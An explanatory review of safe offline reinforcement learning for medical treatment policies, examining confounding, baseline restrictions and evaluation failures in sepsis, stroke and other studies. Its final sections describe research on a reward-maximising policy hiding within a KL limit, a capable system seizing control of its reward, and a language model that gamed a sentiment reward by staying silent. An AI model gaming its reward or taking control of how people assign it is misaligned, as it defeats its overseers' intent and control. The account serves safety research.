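Uncertainty is a reason to reduce an estimated benefit, but not to count it as zero. One way to express the disagreement is to weight losses more heavily than gains. In the three-dose example, if losses and gains count equally, always giving dose 3 is worthwhile when the chance that the dose is bad is below about 18%. If a loss counts three times as much as a gain of the same size, the limit falls to 7%, and if it counts ten times as much, the limit is about 2%. Refusing the gamble however small the chance of harm would require giving losses infinite weight, which few people do in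 other medical decisions.

A poor baseline also weakens the reply because the restriction can then give up improvement without preventing losses. This happened in Laroche and colleagues' random environments, where unrestricted learning from the poorest baseline did better than SPIBB on small datasets, both on average and in the worst runs. Laroche and colleagues knew how poor the baseline was because they had computed the optimum. A hospital can measure how its own patients fare, but its records may not show how much better they could have done. If the records contain only bad treatments, as in Xiao and colleagues' example where pessimism fails, loosening the restriction would not show which untried treatment is good. A controlled trial of an untried treatment could show whether it is good, and would also supply the missing records.

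## What have studies on medical records shown?

Researchers have used hospital records to learn treatment policies for sepsis, stroke and other conditions, and several groups report that their policies would do better than the doctors. Almost all of these gains are estimates from the records. Extrapolation error can inflate them, and so can confounding, because doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill a patient is.

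### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which researchers in London and the United States published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, where doctors give intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) but disagree about how much of each to use. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, a clustering algorithm sorted patients into 750 states by their vital signs and laboratory results. A second algorithm then found which of 25 treatments would most reduce mortality in each state.

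The 25 treatments combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Each decision covers four hours, and the records run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, which makes at most 18 decisions (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026, *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*). The reward was survival at 90 days. The designers estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling and reported that it was higher than the doctors'.

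The AI Clinician could recommend only treatments that clinicians chose relatively often, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The recommended treatment made up more than 5% of recorded decisions in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% or less in the other 237. If doctors chose a treatment 5% of the time, a policy that always chooses it makes it 20 times as likely. The restriction therefore limited the policy to recorded treatments but allowed large departures from usual practice. On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave.

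When a policy departs far from doctors' practice, few records match it for importance sampling, as Gottesman and colleagues found with a similar sepsis policy. In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues reported that, in most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' practice. Gottesman and colleagues had also seen this flaw.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that only the healthiest patients match a no-drug policy. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's result, because a policy that benefited from it would mostly recommend no treatment. But the AI Clinician's recommendations came from a model of patients, and importance sampling was used only afterwards to score the policy. The score can therefore still be too high if the patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy were healthier than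 their assigned states implied.

The reply is more convincing about Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the work. They used their own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. Selecting patients this way removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of how patients respond by using it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. This shows that the model reproduces the average result of what doctors already do, but not that it is right about treatments that 5% of doctors chose. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and say that it needs prospective testing first.

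### Did reweighting make the patients comparable?

Importance sampling can correct for doctors' choices if the weights are right. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger ones. If we weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, each treated older patient counts as 1.25 patients and each treated younger patient as 5. The treated and untreated groups then each represent 100 older and 100 younger patients. This similarity is called *covariate balance*. Medical statisticians routinely check for it, but Spear and colleagues note that offline reinforcement learning studies seldom do.

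A check on the sepsis data used the same 25 treatments and a model that predicted the doctors' choices. On the test records, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two decisions, or the first four when the treatments were reduced to five levels of fluid. After that, the weights varied so much that the calculation sometimes produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of stabilising the weights only appeared to restore balance. One method caps large weights. After many decisions nearly every weight reaches the cap, so nearly all patients count equally, as they would with no weighting.

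Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies are at high risk of bias or the available checks are inadequate for long sequences. The second explanation deserves more emphasis than they give it. They applied a conventional limit of 0.25 to the difference between groups, but they divided each difference by its standard error. On that scale, chance alone produces an average difference of about 0.8 even when the weights are perfect, so exceeding the limit is weak evidence of bias.

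The study's check also requires patients on different treatments to stay alike at later decisions. But if a vasopressor works, patients who received it should have higher blood pressure four hours later, so some of the imbalance could be an effect of treatment. Passing the check would not rule out confounding either, because patients can be alike in their recorded characteristics and still differ in an unrecorded one. The study found no evidence that the weights made patients comparable over 18 decisions, but it does not prove that the sepsis estimates are biased.

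### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found that a gain that looked statistically sound depended on how the reward treated illness at admission. The study used records of 44,894 patients admitted to South Korean stroke centres since April 2018. The policy made one decision in the acute phase and another at discharge, each time choosing among six options that differed in their use of antiplatelet drugs and anticoagulants (both prevent clots) and of statins (which lower cholesterol).

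The main part of the reward was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided this score by 6 and made it negative, so a gain of 0.167 corresponds to one point less disability. The reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery.

Rhee tested five families of algorithms: CQL, BCQ, IQL, plain imitation and the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict actions from recorded sequences. With the same reward, none showed a reliable improvement over the physicians, and IQL did worse. The study included 14 reward designs but did not test every design with every algorithm. The main analysis used only CQL, which lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and judged its policies by fitted Q-evaluation.

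| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| With the penalty, prognosis removed from the final outcome only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| With the penalty, prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The first gain is barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 reward designs, but the second would (p = 0.0002). To remove prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts that did not include treatment, then used the difference between actual and predicted disability as the new reward. When Rhee also removed prognosis from the penalty, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291), which is about 0.015 points of disability.

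The same thing happened with disability after one year, which was recorded for 35,744 patients. The estimated gain was +0.0133 with the ordinary reward and −0.0004 after Rhee removed prognosis.

### How severity can look like a treatment effect

Suppose 100 patients with mild strokes will end with a disability score of 1, and 100 with severe strokes will end with a score of 4. Two drugs, A and B, have no effect on any patient. Doctors prefer A for mild strokes and B for severe ones.

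| | Mild patients | Severe patients | Average disability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 20 | 1.6 | −0.27 |
| Drug B | 20 | 80 | 3.4 | −0.57 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | −0.42 |

If an evaluation does not separate mild from severe strokes, drug A's average reward comes out as −0.27. A policy of giving everyone A then seems to gain 0.15 over the doctors, although its true gain is zero. Subtracting each patient's expected disability, 1 or 4, from the actual score makes every patient's reward zero, so the two drugs look the same and the apparent gain disappears.

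Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*, because the reward contains information about how ill patients were at the start. But including severity in the reward does not by itself create a false gain. If the evaluation compared A with B separately among mild and severe patients, it would find no difference even with the original reward. More generally, both policies treat the same patients, so subtracting a number fixed at admission shifts both values equally and cannot change the true difference between them.

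The fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025 therefore suggests that the original evaluation did not fully account for severity, even though the state included 421 features. Part of the fall may have other causes, because the adjusted reward also omitted the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery, and CQL appears to have learned a separate policy from each reward.

CQL's conservatism did not prevent the false signal. CQL guards against treatments that are rare in the records, but each drug in the example has 100 recorded patients. The error comes from which patients received the drug, and CQL's penalty does not account for that.

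A standard check for confounding also missed the problem. The *E-value* measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally be reassuring, but severity was a recorded factor, so the check did not address it. Rhee also had to improvise a formula to convert policy values into the risk ratios that an E-value requires, and other reasonable choices in that formula gave E-values as high as 302.

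Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning suggest the same thing. In one, Rhee used separate models to predict outcomes with and without a statin. The apparent benefit of statins fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088 after Rhee removed the effect of prognosis. In the other, none of three treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes, which these drugs are mainly meant to prevent.

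The study also has limitations. Its estimate moved from +0.0101 to −0.0065 and then to +0.0025 as Rhee adjusted one part of the reward and then the other. These swings are about as large as the gains being measured, so the last figure is hardly more trustworthy than the first. About 98% of the state features did not change between the two decisions, which makes this close to a one-step problem. The hospitals also followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee is the only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. JLK gains no obvious advantage from a finding that a learned policy does not beat physicians, but independent replication would still be valuable.

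### Gains from restricted policies

Two other studies report that restricted policies would do better than clinicians. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers steroids that reduce inflammation.

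| | Loop diuretics | Glucocorticoids in sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 36,570 stays at one US hospital | 3,070 patients, and 372 from a second database |
| Daily decision | Give the drug or not | Dose, in steps of 50 mg |
| Restriction | BCQ, pessimism about uncertain actions, deferral to clinicians | CQL |
| Main evaluation | Weighted importance sampling on the following year's patients | Fitted Q-evaluation |
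| Estimate for clinicians | 6.2% mortality | Value of 1.84 |
| Estimate for the learned policy | 5.7% mortality | Value of 1.94 |

The diuretic policy stays much closer to practice than the AI Clinician does. Lee and colleagues grouped patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, whether to give a diuretic seemed to make little difference, so the policy leaves the decision to the clinician. In 22, it recommends what most clinicians already do. In the remaining two, it always recommends the drug, while clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

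This closeness made the policy possible to evaluate, with an effective sample size of 3,168 out of 6,805 test stays. When Lee and colleagues removed the deferral rule, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation records, and they report "no viable policy". In a basic check of their method, estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy was 6.2%, the same as the actual figure.

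The estimated reduction in mortality across all test patients was 0.52 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 1.05. Lee and colleagues call this significant (p = 0.03) because they used a one-sided test, but the interval includes zero. The result was clearer among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two divergent states, where estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. However, earlier treatment affects which patients reach those states, so the two figures may describe somewhat different patients.

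Confounding could also produce the reduction. Patients in the two divergent states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why clinicians hesitated to give the drug. If clinicians withheld it mainly from the frailest of these patients, those who received it would have done better even if the drug had no effect. Reducing 243 features to 60 states makes this more likely, because each state can mix mild and severe cases, as in the stroke example. Lee and colleagues call unmeasured confounding a fundamental limitation of off-policy evaluation and say that the policy needs prospective validation.

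The evidence for the glucocorticoid policy is weaker. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients in the main database died, so these rewards average +0.23. Smaller rewards for better organ function and blood glucose could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over the seven days studied. The average under the clinicians' practice therefore cannot exceed about 1.28, yet fitted Q-evaluation estimated it at 1.84. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. An evaluation with an error this large is not a sound basis for a claimed improvement of 0.10. The confidence intervals of the two policies do not overlap, but they do not account for this kind of error.

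The policy mainly recommends giving steroids less often than clinicians did, and confounding would be expected to produce the same recommendation. On the first day, the policy gives steroids to 55% of patients, while clinicians gave them to 63%. In the second database the figures were 22% and 47%. If doctors give steroids to patients who are getting worse, untreated days will be followed by better outcomes even when the drug helps. Zhang and colleagues also excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so the untreated days in their data come from patients who received the drug at some other time.

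*Time-varying associations between corticosteroid dose and hospital mortality in ARDS* shows how hard it can be to correct for such choices. It covers patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, whose records come from the same main database. Weighting balanced 94% of the recorded characteristics for low doses in the first days. For high doses after about two weeks, it balanced only 35%, and the effective sample size had fallen from 481 to 19.

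Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their records may not capture control of the infection's source, antibiotic decisions or clinicians' judgement. They write that CQL cannot remove residual confounding or bias from how doctors select treatments, and that readers should treat the policy as a source of hypotheses. The sedation study by Yuan and colleagues has the same weakness.

### A trial in 16 patients

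None of these policies treated patients in the studies described. Wang and colleagues did later run a trial of their insulin policy for type 2 diabetes, which they had trained partly to reproduce clinicians' doses. They first compared it with physicians in a blinded review of hospital cases, where it did better than junior and intermediate-level doctors. They then used it in 16 patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

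The trial was meant to show that the system can run on a ward, and it did. It does not show that the policy is better than the doctors, because there was no comparison group and glucose often improves when patients receive closer attention. The absence of severe events is weak evidence of safety, because with 16 patients, a true rate as high as 17% would still produce no events about 5% of the time.

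The trial did not test the baseline restriction either. Every patient received doses from the same policy, so the results cannot show what its training on clinicians' doses contributed. To measure that, a trial would have to compare versions of the policy with different degrees of restriction.

### Why a restriction leaves confounding in place

A restriction reduces extrapolation error by keeping the policy away from treatments with few records, but confounding can distort the estimates however many records a treatment has. To see the difference, suppose that drug A in the stroke example adds half a point of disability for every patient who takes it, while doctors prescribe as before.

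| | Average disability in the records | Average if everyone received the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Drug B | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The doctors' patients have an average disability score of 2.75. Giving everyone drug A appears to lower that average by 0.65 points but actually raises it by 0.25. If the state does not distinguish mild from severe strokes, SPIBB with a threshold of 20 records would switch everyone to drug A, because each drug has 100 records.

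Staying close to the doctors' practice limits the harm from a wrong estimate of the drugs' effects but doesn't correct the estimate. A policy that gives drug A in one decision out of ten, and otherwise does what the doctors do, raises disability by 0.025 points. In the records, however, it appears to lower disability by 0.065 points, so with enough patients it would pass a statistical test against the baseline. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Assigning the two drugs at random would give each to a similar mix of mild and severe patients, and drug A's half-point disadvantage would appear in the results.

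## When does closeness to the baseline fail to prevent harm?

Confounding is one of several problems that staying close to the baseline does not solve. A policy close to current practice can improve the average outcome while harming some patients, and it can lead patients into states known to be dangerous. Conditions can also change after the records end. If nobody has written the baseline down, the learned policy stays close only to a model of it.

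### When a gain in one outcome pays for a loss in another

A single reward adds different outcomes together. Suppose a new insulin policy adds two hours of good glucose control per patient but injures the kidneys of one more patient in every hundred. If the designers count a kidney injury as equal to 100 hours of control, the policy gains two hours per patient and loses the equivalent of one, so it passes any test based on the total.

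*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) gives each outcome its own reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy must be at most ζ worse than the baseline on each reward. Among the policies that meet this condition, the method looks for the one with the highest weighted total, using weights chosen by the user. Badly chosen weights can therefore make the method miss a better policy, but they should not make any outcome that has its own reward much worse than under the baseline.

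The method extends Soft-SPIBB, which gives each state an error budget ε for changes to the baseline. It also requires the new policy's average estimated advantage over the baseline to be non-negative in every state, for each outcome separately. If the estimates show the increase in kidney injuries, the method rejects the insulin policy whatever the weights are.

The loss on each outcome is guaranteed to be at most εVmax/(1−γ), the same limit that Soft-SPIBB gives for a single reward. This limit holds in every state, so it also protects any group of patients that the state description identifies. If the states mix a group with other patients, the other patients' gains can hide that group's losses, so the limit does not protect the group.

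The limit was too loose to be useful in the experiments. With γ = 0.99 and ε between 0.01 and 1, it allows losses of 1 to 100 times Vmax, while two policies can differ by at most 2Vmax. The evidence for safety again comes from simulations. On 10 × 10 grids with randomly placed pits, one reward measured how quickly the agent reached the goal and the other how long it spent in pits. A policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either. Maximising the weighted total of the two rewards often produced policies that failed, regardless of how much data was available. Adding only the advantage constraints helped with large datasets but not with small ones. With both constraints and a tuned budget, the failure rate stayed below the permitted 10% for datasets of 10 to 2,000 runs. Satija and colleagues tuned the budget on a simulated grid where they could measure true performance, which a hospital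 cannot do.

They also applied the method to records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, defining states and treatments as the AI Clinician's designers did. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 whenever the policy chose a treatment with fewer than ten records in that state, so closeness to common practice was measured as a separate outcome. The table shows estimates from a method that combines importance sampling with a model of values. The clinicians scored 64.8 for survival and 13.6 for rare treatments, and a lower rare-treatment score is better.

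| Weights (survival, avoiding rare treatments) | Weighted total only: survival | Weighted total only: rare treatments | Multi-objective SPIBB: survival | Multi-objective SPIBB: rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 97.7 | 27.6 | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| 1, 1 | 87.2 | 2.4 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 58.3 | 0.04 | 76.1 | 0.07 |
| 0, 0 | −89.4 | 23.0 | 67.7 | 13.2 |

In the last row, the learners had no goal. The unconstrained learner's policy would kill most patients, according to the estimate, while multi-objective SPIBB stayed near the clinicians. In the first row, the constraints seem to prevent a large gain in survival, but a score of 97.7 means that at least 98.8% of patients survive, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care. Confounding may also affect every figure in the table.

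In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians usually give no drugs to raise blood pressure. A policy trained only on survival recommended these drugs in 562 of those states, often in large doses, while the multi-objective policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. Deleting unusual treatments from the training data worked badly. When Satija and colleagues removed every treatment with fewer than 100 records, the ordinary learner's estimated survival score fell to 11.3, while keeping the records and penalising rare treatments gave 86.8.

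### When a treatment saves some patients and kills others

Even a separate guarantee for every outcome concerns averages, whereas Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) consider harm to individuals in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. They start from the medical principle "do no harm", under which killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. An ordinary reward cannot express this difference because it depends only on what happened, not on what would have happened under the other treatment.

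Suppose 82% of patients survive with a treatment and 70% without it. At least two very different populations fit these figures.

| Per 100 patients | No one harmed | As many harmed as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 70 | 52 |
| Survive only with treatment | 12 | 30 |
| Survive only without treatment | 0 | 18 |
| Die either way | 18 | 0 |

No study can tell these populations apart from survival rates alone, because nobody receives both options. A randomised trial shows only that survival rises by 12 points. Call that rise τ and the share of patients whom treatment kills h. The share it saves is then τ + h. If saving a patient is worth G, killing one costs L and giving the treatment costs c, the expected gain from treating is

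G(τ + h) − Lh − c.

When G = L, h cancels and the average effect is enough. With G = 1, L = 2 and c = 0, treatment produces an average gain of 0.12 per patient in the first population and an average loss of 0.06 per patient in the second.

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest possible h from the two survival rates, then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy. Their recommendation depends on which comparison policy they use. If the baseline is never to treat, the method recommends treatment only once survival with it reaches 85%, so these patients go untreated. If the baseline is always to treat, the method keeps treating them. If the comparison is with the best possible policy, the threshold is 80% and the patients are treated. The data can't determine whether the treatment is worthwhile, so a worst-case comparison with current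 practice preserves that practice, whether it is to treat or not.

The method was applied to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a thin tube into the artery leading to the lungs. The records cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the procedure appeared to raise 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors did not assign it at random, so unrecorded differences in how ill the patients were could explain some of that increase.

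One set of rules used only a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. With G = L, the rule recommended the procedure for patients without an order whose chance of survival was below 50%. As L rose to twice G, the rule based on never using the procedure recommended it for fewer patients, and finally for none. As L fell to half of G, the rule based on always using it recommended it for almost everyone without an order and most of those with one, even where the average effect was harmful.

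For more flexible rules, the records put only loose limits on individual harm. A policy that almost never used the procedure might deny a life-saving test to as many as 25% of patients, and one that almost always used it might kill up to 30%. More records of the same kind would make these limits more precise, but the true figure could still be anywhere between zero and the limit. Closeness to the baseline gives some protection, because a policy that changes a single decision for 5% of patients can cause the deaths of at most that 5%.

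### When the baseline takes dangerous actions

SPIBB copies the baseline's actions where records are scarce, including dangerous ones. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, a filter that removes actions likely to lead to states known to be unsafe.

The user has to supply a list of unsafe states and a list of target states, such as a patient with stable glucose who is ready to leave intensive care. The method must also know which states can follow each action, though not how often they do. It then works as follows:

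1. Use the records to calculate an interval for the probability of each possible next state. Intervals are wider for actions with fewer records.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability, among all those the intervals allow, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Assume that the safest available actions follow.
3. Remove the action unless this probability is above 1 − θ.
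4. Remove the same actions from the baseline and share their probability equally among the remaining ones. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of reaching a target safely if the agent takes the safest actions from then on. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and, in three of the four test problems, θ = 0.2.

A shield that applies a 20% risk limit to each action separately is weaker than a 20% limit on the policy's total risk. Suppose an action has a 19% chance of disaster and otherwise returns the patient to a state where a completely safe action is available. The shield allows the action every time, because it ignores risks already taken. A policy that takes the action up to ten times has an 88% chance of disaster. Galesloot and colleagues chose to ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

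The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes, which is hard to satisfy with little data. One test problem has 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action, so the method divides δ among 800 transitions. The SPIBB threshold for this problem was three records of an action. With that many, the margin on each probability is 1.27, and the interval rules out almost nothing. With 100 records, the margin is still 0.22. Where no action passes, the software allows the action that looks safest and any others close to it, and the guarantee no longer applies.

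Shielding also changes the baseline that SPIBB improves on. In the three-dose example, the baseline gives doses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the shield removes dose 1, the other two each receive half of its probability, so dose 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.4. SPIBB then copies the 0.4 because dose 3 has only three records. Any improvement guarantee is relative to this new baseline, whose value nobody has observed.

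In simulations, the shield helped most with small datasets. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and compared both the average and the worst 1% of runs. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies almost never had a negative value, although with little data they avoided the holes without reaching the goal. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

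The comparison favours the shield in two ways. The shield uses information about which states can follow each action, which ordinary SPIBB does not. The baselines were also unusually unsafe, since they acted at random half the time in three of the problems and 95% of the time in the other. An experienced clinician takes far fewer obviously dangerous actions, so a shield would have fewer to remove. It could still prevent a rare mistake, provided someone had listed the resulting state as unsafe.

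### When conditions change

If a hospital begins to admit sicker patients or switches to a faster-acting insulin, it no longer knows the baseline's rate of harm. A limit on likelihood ratios still applies, because it compares the two policies under the new conditions, but it limits harm only relative to that unknown rate. A limit of ten keeps seizures to at most one in 1,000 patients if the baseline's rate is one in 10,000, but allows up to one in 50 if that rate has risen to one in 500.

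SPIBB is more exposed because it uses old records to decide which actions are better. In the three-dose example, it moves 60% of patients from dose 1 to dose 2 to gain 0.03. If a faster insulin lowers the value of dose 2 from 0.55 to 0.25 and leaves dose 1 at 0.50, the move loses 0.15 instead. More of the old records would only increase confidence in the wrong choice. Satija and colleagues list changing environments among the problems their method does not address.

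One remedy is to test a candidate policy on its predicted future performance, as the version of HCPI for changing conditions does. This suits gradual trends. If a policy's estimated value has fallen from 0.60 to 0.58 to 0.56 over three quarters, a forecast of 0.54 is more useful than the average of 0.58. But a new drug or disease can change outcomes suddenly, with no earlier trend to base a forecast on.

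A hospital can also monitor results after deployment. If one patient in 50 has a seizure, the hospital has a 95% chance of seeing at least one seizure among the first 150 patients. But monitoring detects the problem only after patients have been hurt, and only if the hospital recognises the seizures as a sign of change. Keeping some patients on the old policy would help show whether the new policy or the new conditions were responsible.

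Large datasets do not remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

### When the baseline is an estimate

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) covers the case where nobody knows the baseline's action probabilities, and gives SPIBB the recorded action frequencies instead. If clinicians gave a dose to 12 of 40 patients in some state, the estimated baseline gives it with probability 0.3. In states that never occur in the records, the estimated baseline chooses among all actions with equal probability.

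Their theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It adds an extra term to the loss that SPIBB's guarantee allows:

(2Rmax/(1−γ)) × √((3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2n)).

Rmax is the largest absolute reward, n is the number of recorded sequences, and the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. The proof splits the possible loss into two parts. The first is the loss relative to the estimated baseline, which SPIBB's theorem covers because the estimated baseline could itself have produced the records. The second is the difference in value between the estimated and real baselines, which is small if the records represent the real baseline well.

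A more cautious SPIBB threshold cannot reduce the second part. Simão and colleagues observe that if it could, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. The second part shrinks only with more sequences. A few very long hospital stays are not enough, because later states in a stay depend on earlier ones.

The guarantee is again too loose for realistic datasets. For 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, Rmax = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, the extra term is about 5 with 10,000 sequences, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 25 million. In simulations with 50 states, however, SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. From about 100 sequences onward, its worst results were similar with either baseline.

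Estimating the baseline reduced performance more in the helicopter task, where position and speed are continuous and the theorem does not apply. The true baseline had an average value of 2.27. Simão and colleagues estimated it both with a neural network and with pseudo-counts based on similar states, using 1,000 datasets of each size.

| Baseline given to SPIBB | Average value, 3,000 transitions | Runs that beat the true baseline | Average value, 10,000 transitions | Runs that beat the true baseline |
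|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 2.85 | 93% | 3.34 | 99% |
| Neural network | 2.29 | 58% | 2.97 | 97% |
| Pseudo-counts | 2.23 | 51% | 2.75 | 93% |

Unrestricted learning averaged −0.77 on the small datasets and 0.25 on the large ones, so even a rough baseline was much better than none. But with 3,000 transitions, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did little better than the helicopter's existing policy.

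### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Simão and colleagues show that a small error in the estimated baseline changes its average value only slightly. But a small error can still allow a rare disaster. If clinicians never give 60 units of insulin but the estimated baseline gives that dose once in 100 decisions, a policy kept close to the estimate can give it too.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no choice. The trusted person takes an action with probability 0, while the imitator and the new policy both take it with probability 1%. The KL divergence of the new policy from the imitator is 0, and the divergence of the trusted person from the imitator, which training tries to minimise, is 0.01. But the divergence of the new policy from the trusted person is infinite. The developer controls the first two divergences, and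 keeping them small does not prevent the forbidden action.

An optimiser can amplify the imitator's error as well as copy it. A policy that always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats from the imitator, which is 4.6 nats for p = 1%. A likelihood-ratio limit or a quantilizer that relies on the imitator has the same weakness, since a factor of 10 would let the action's probability rise from 1% to 10%.

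More training data might be expected to solve the problem by driving such probabilities towards zero. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows why this may fail in new situations. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the trusted people's behaviour and initially gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has five steps:

1. Take any program that fits the records, such as one that reproduces how clinicians dose insulin up to 2029.
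2. Construct a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first admission of 2030, and from then on chooses actions to maximise the reward.
3. Suppose the second program is k bits longer. It then starts with 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions about every recorded decision, so no amount of evidence from before 2030 changes this ratio.
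4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives roughly a 2⁻ᵏ share of its belief to the idea that the clinicians will now maximise the reward.
5. A new policy can act on that idea. It pays a KL cost of about 0.7k nats for the switch and almost nothing afterwards, because the imitator quickly comes to expect more of the same behaviour.

With k = 20, the share is about one in a million and the switch adds 14 nats of divergence from the baseline. A program that searches for high-reward actions would need much more than 20 extra bits. At 1,000 bits the divergence is about 690 nats. A strict limit on the total would rule that out, but a limit of 0.1 nats per decision, pooled over 7,000 decisions, would allow it. The divergence does not depend on how long the policy continues after the switch, or directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple events that have never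 happened harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows extraordinarily slowly.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Its imitator is *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run. The new event and the reward must both have short descriptions, as must a number that combines the target value with the probability the imitator assigned to past events. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy with a low KL divergence from the imitator exists, not that training would find it. That policy is dangerous only if the reward is flawed so that earning nearly the maximum involves harm. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a capable system that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it.

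### A language model that learned to say nothing

Developers commonly train a language model first to predict text and then to earn a reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original predictor. Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in this setting, using Mixtral, an openly available model. One copy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and another wrote the student's. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

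Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty, but it became too weak to matter once the teacher found a rewarding strategy. A penalty strong enough to avoid this problem prevented learning altogether. They instead gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the model predicted more silence. It also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same strategy with moderate success.

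A budget of 10 nats lets the trained teacher always produce a pattern that has a probability of only one in 22,026 conversations under the model of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real human behaviour than from the model. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the budget per token was smaller.

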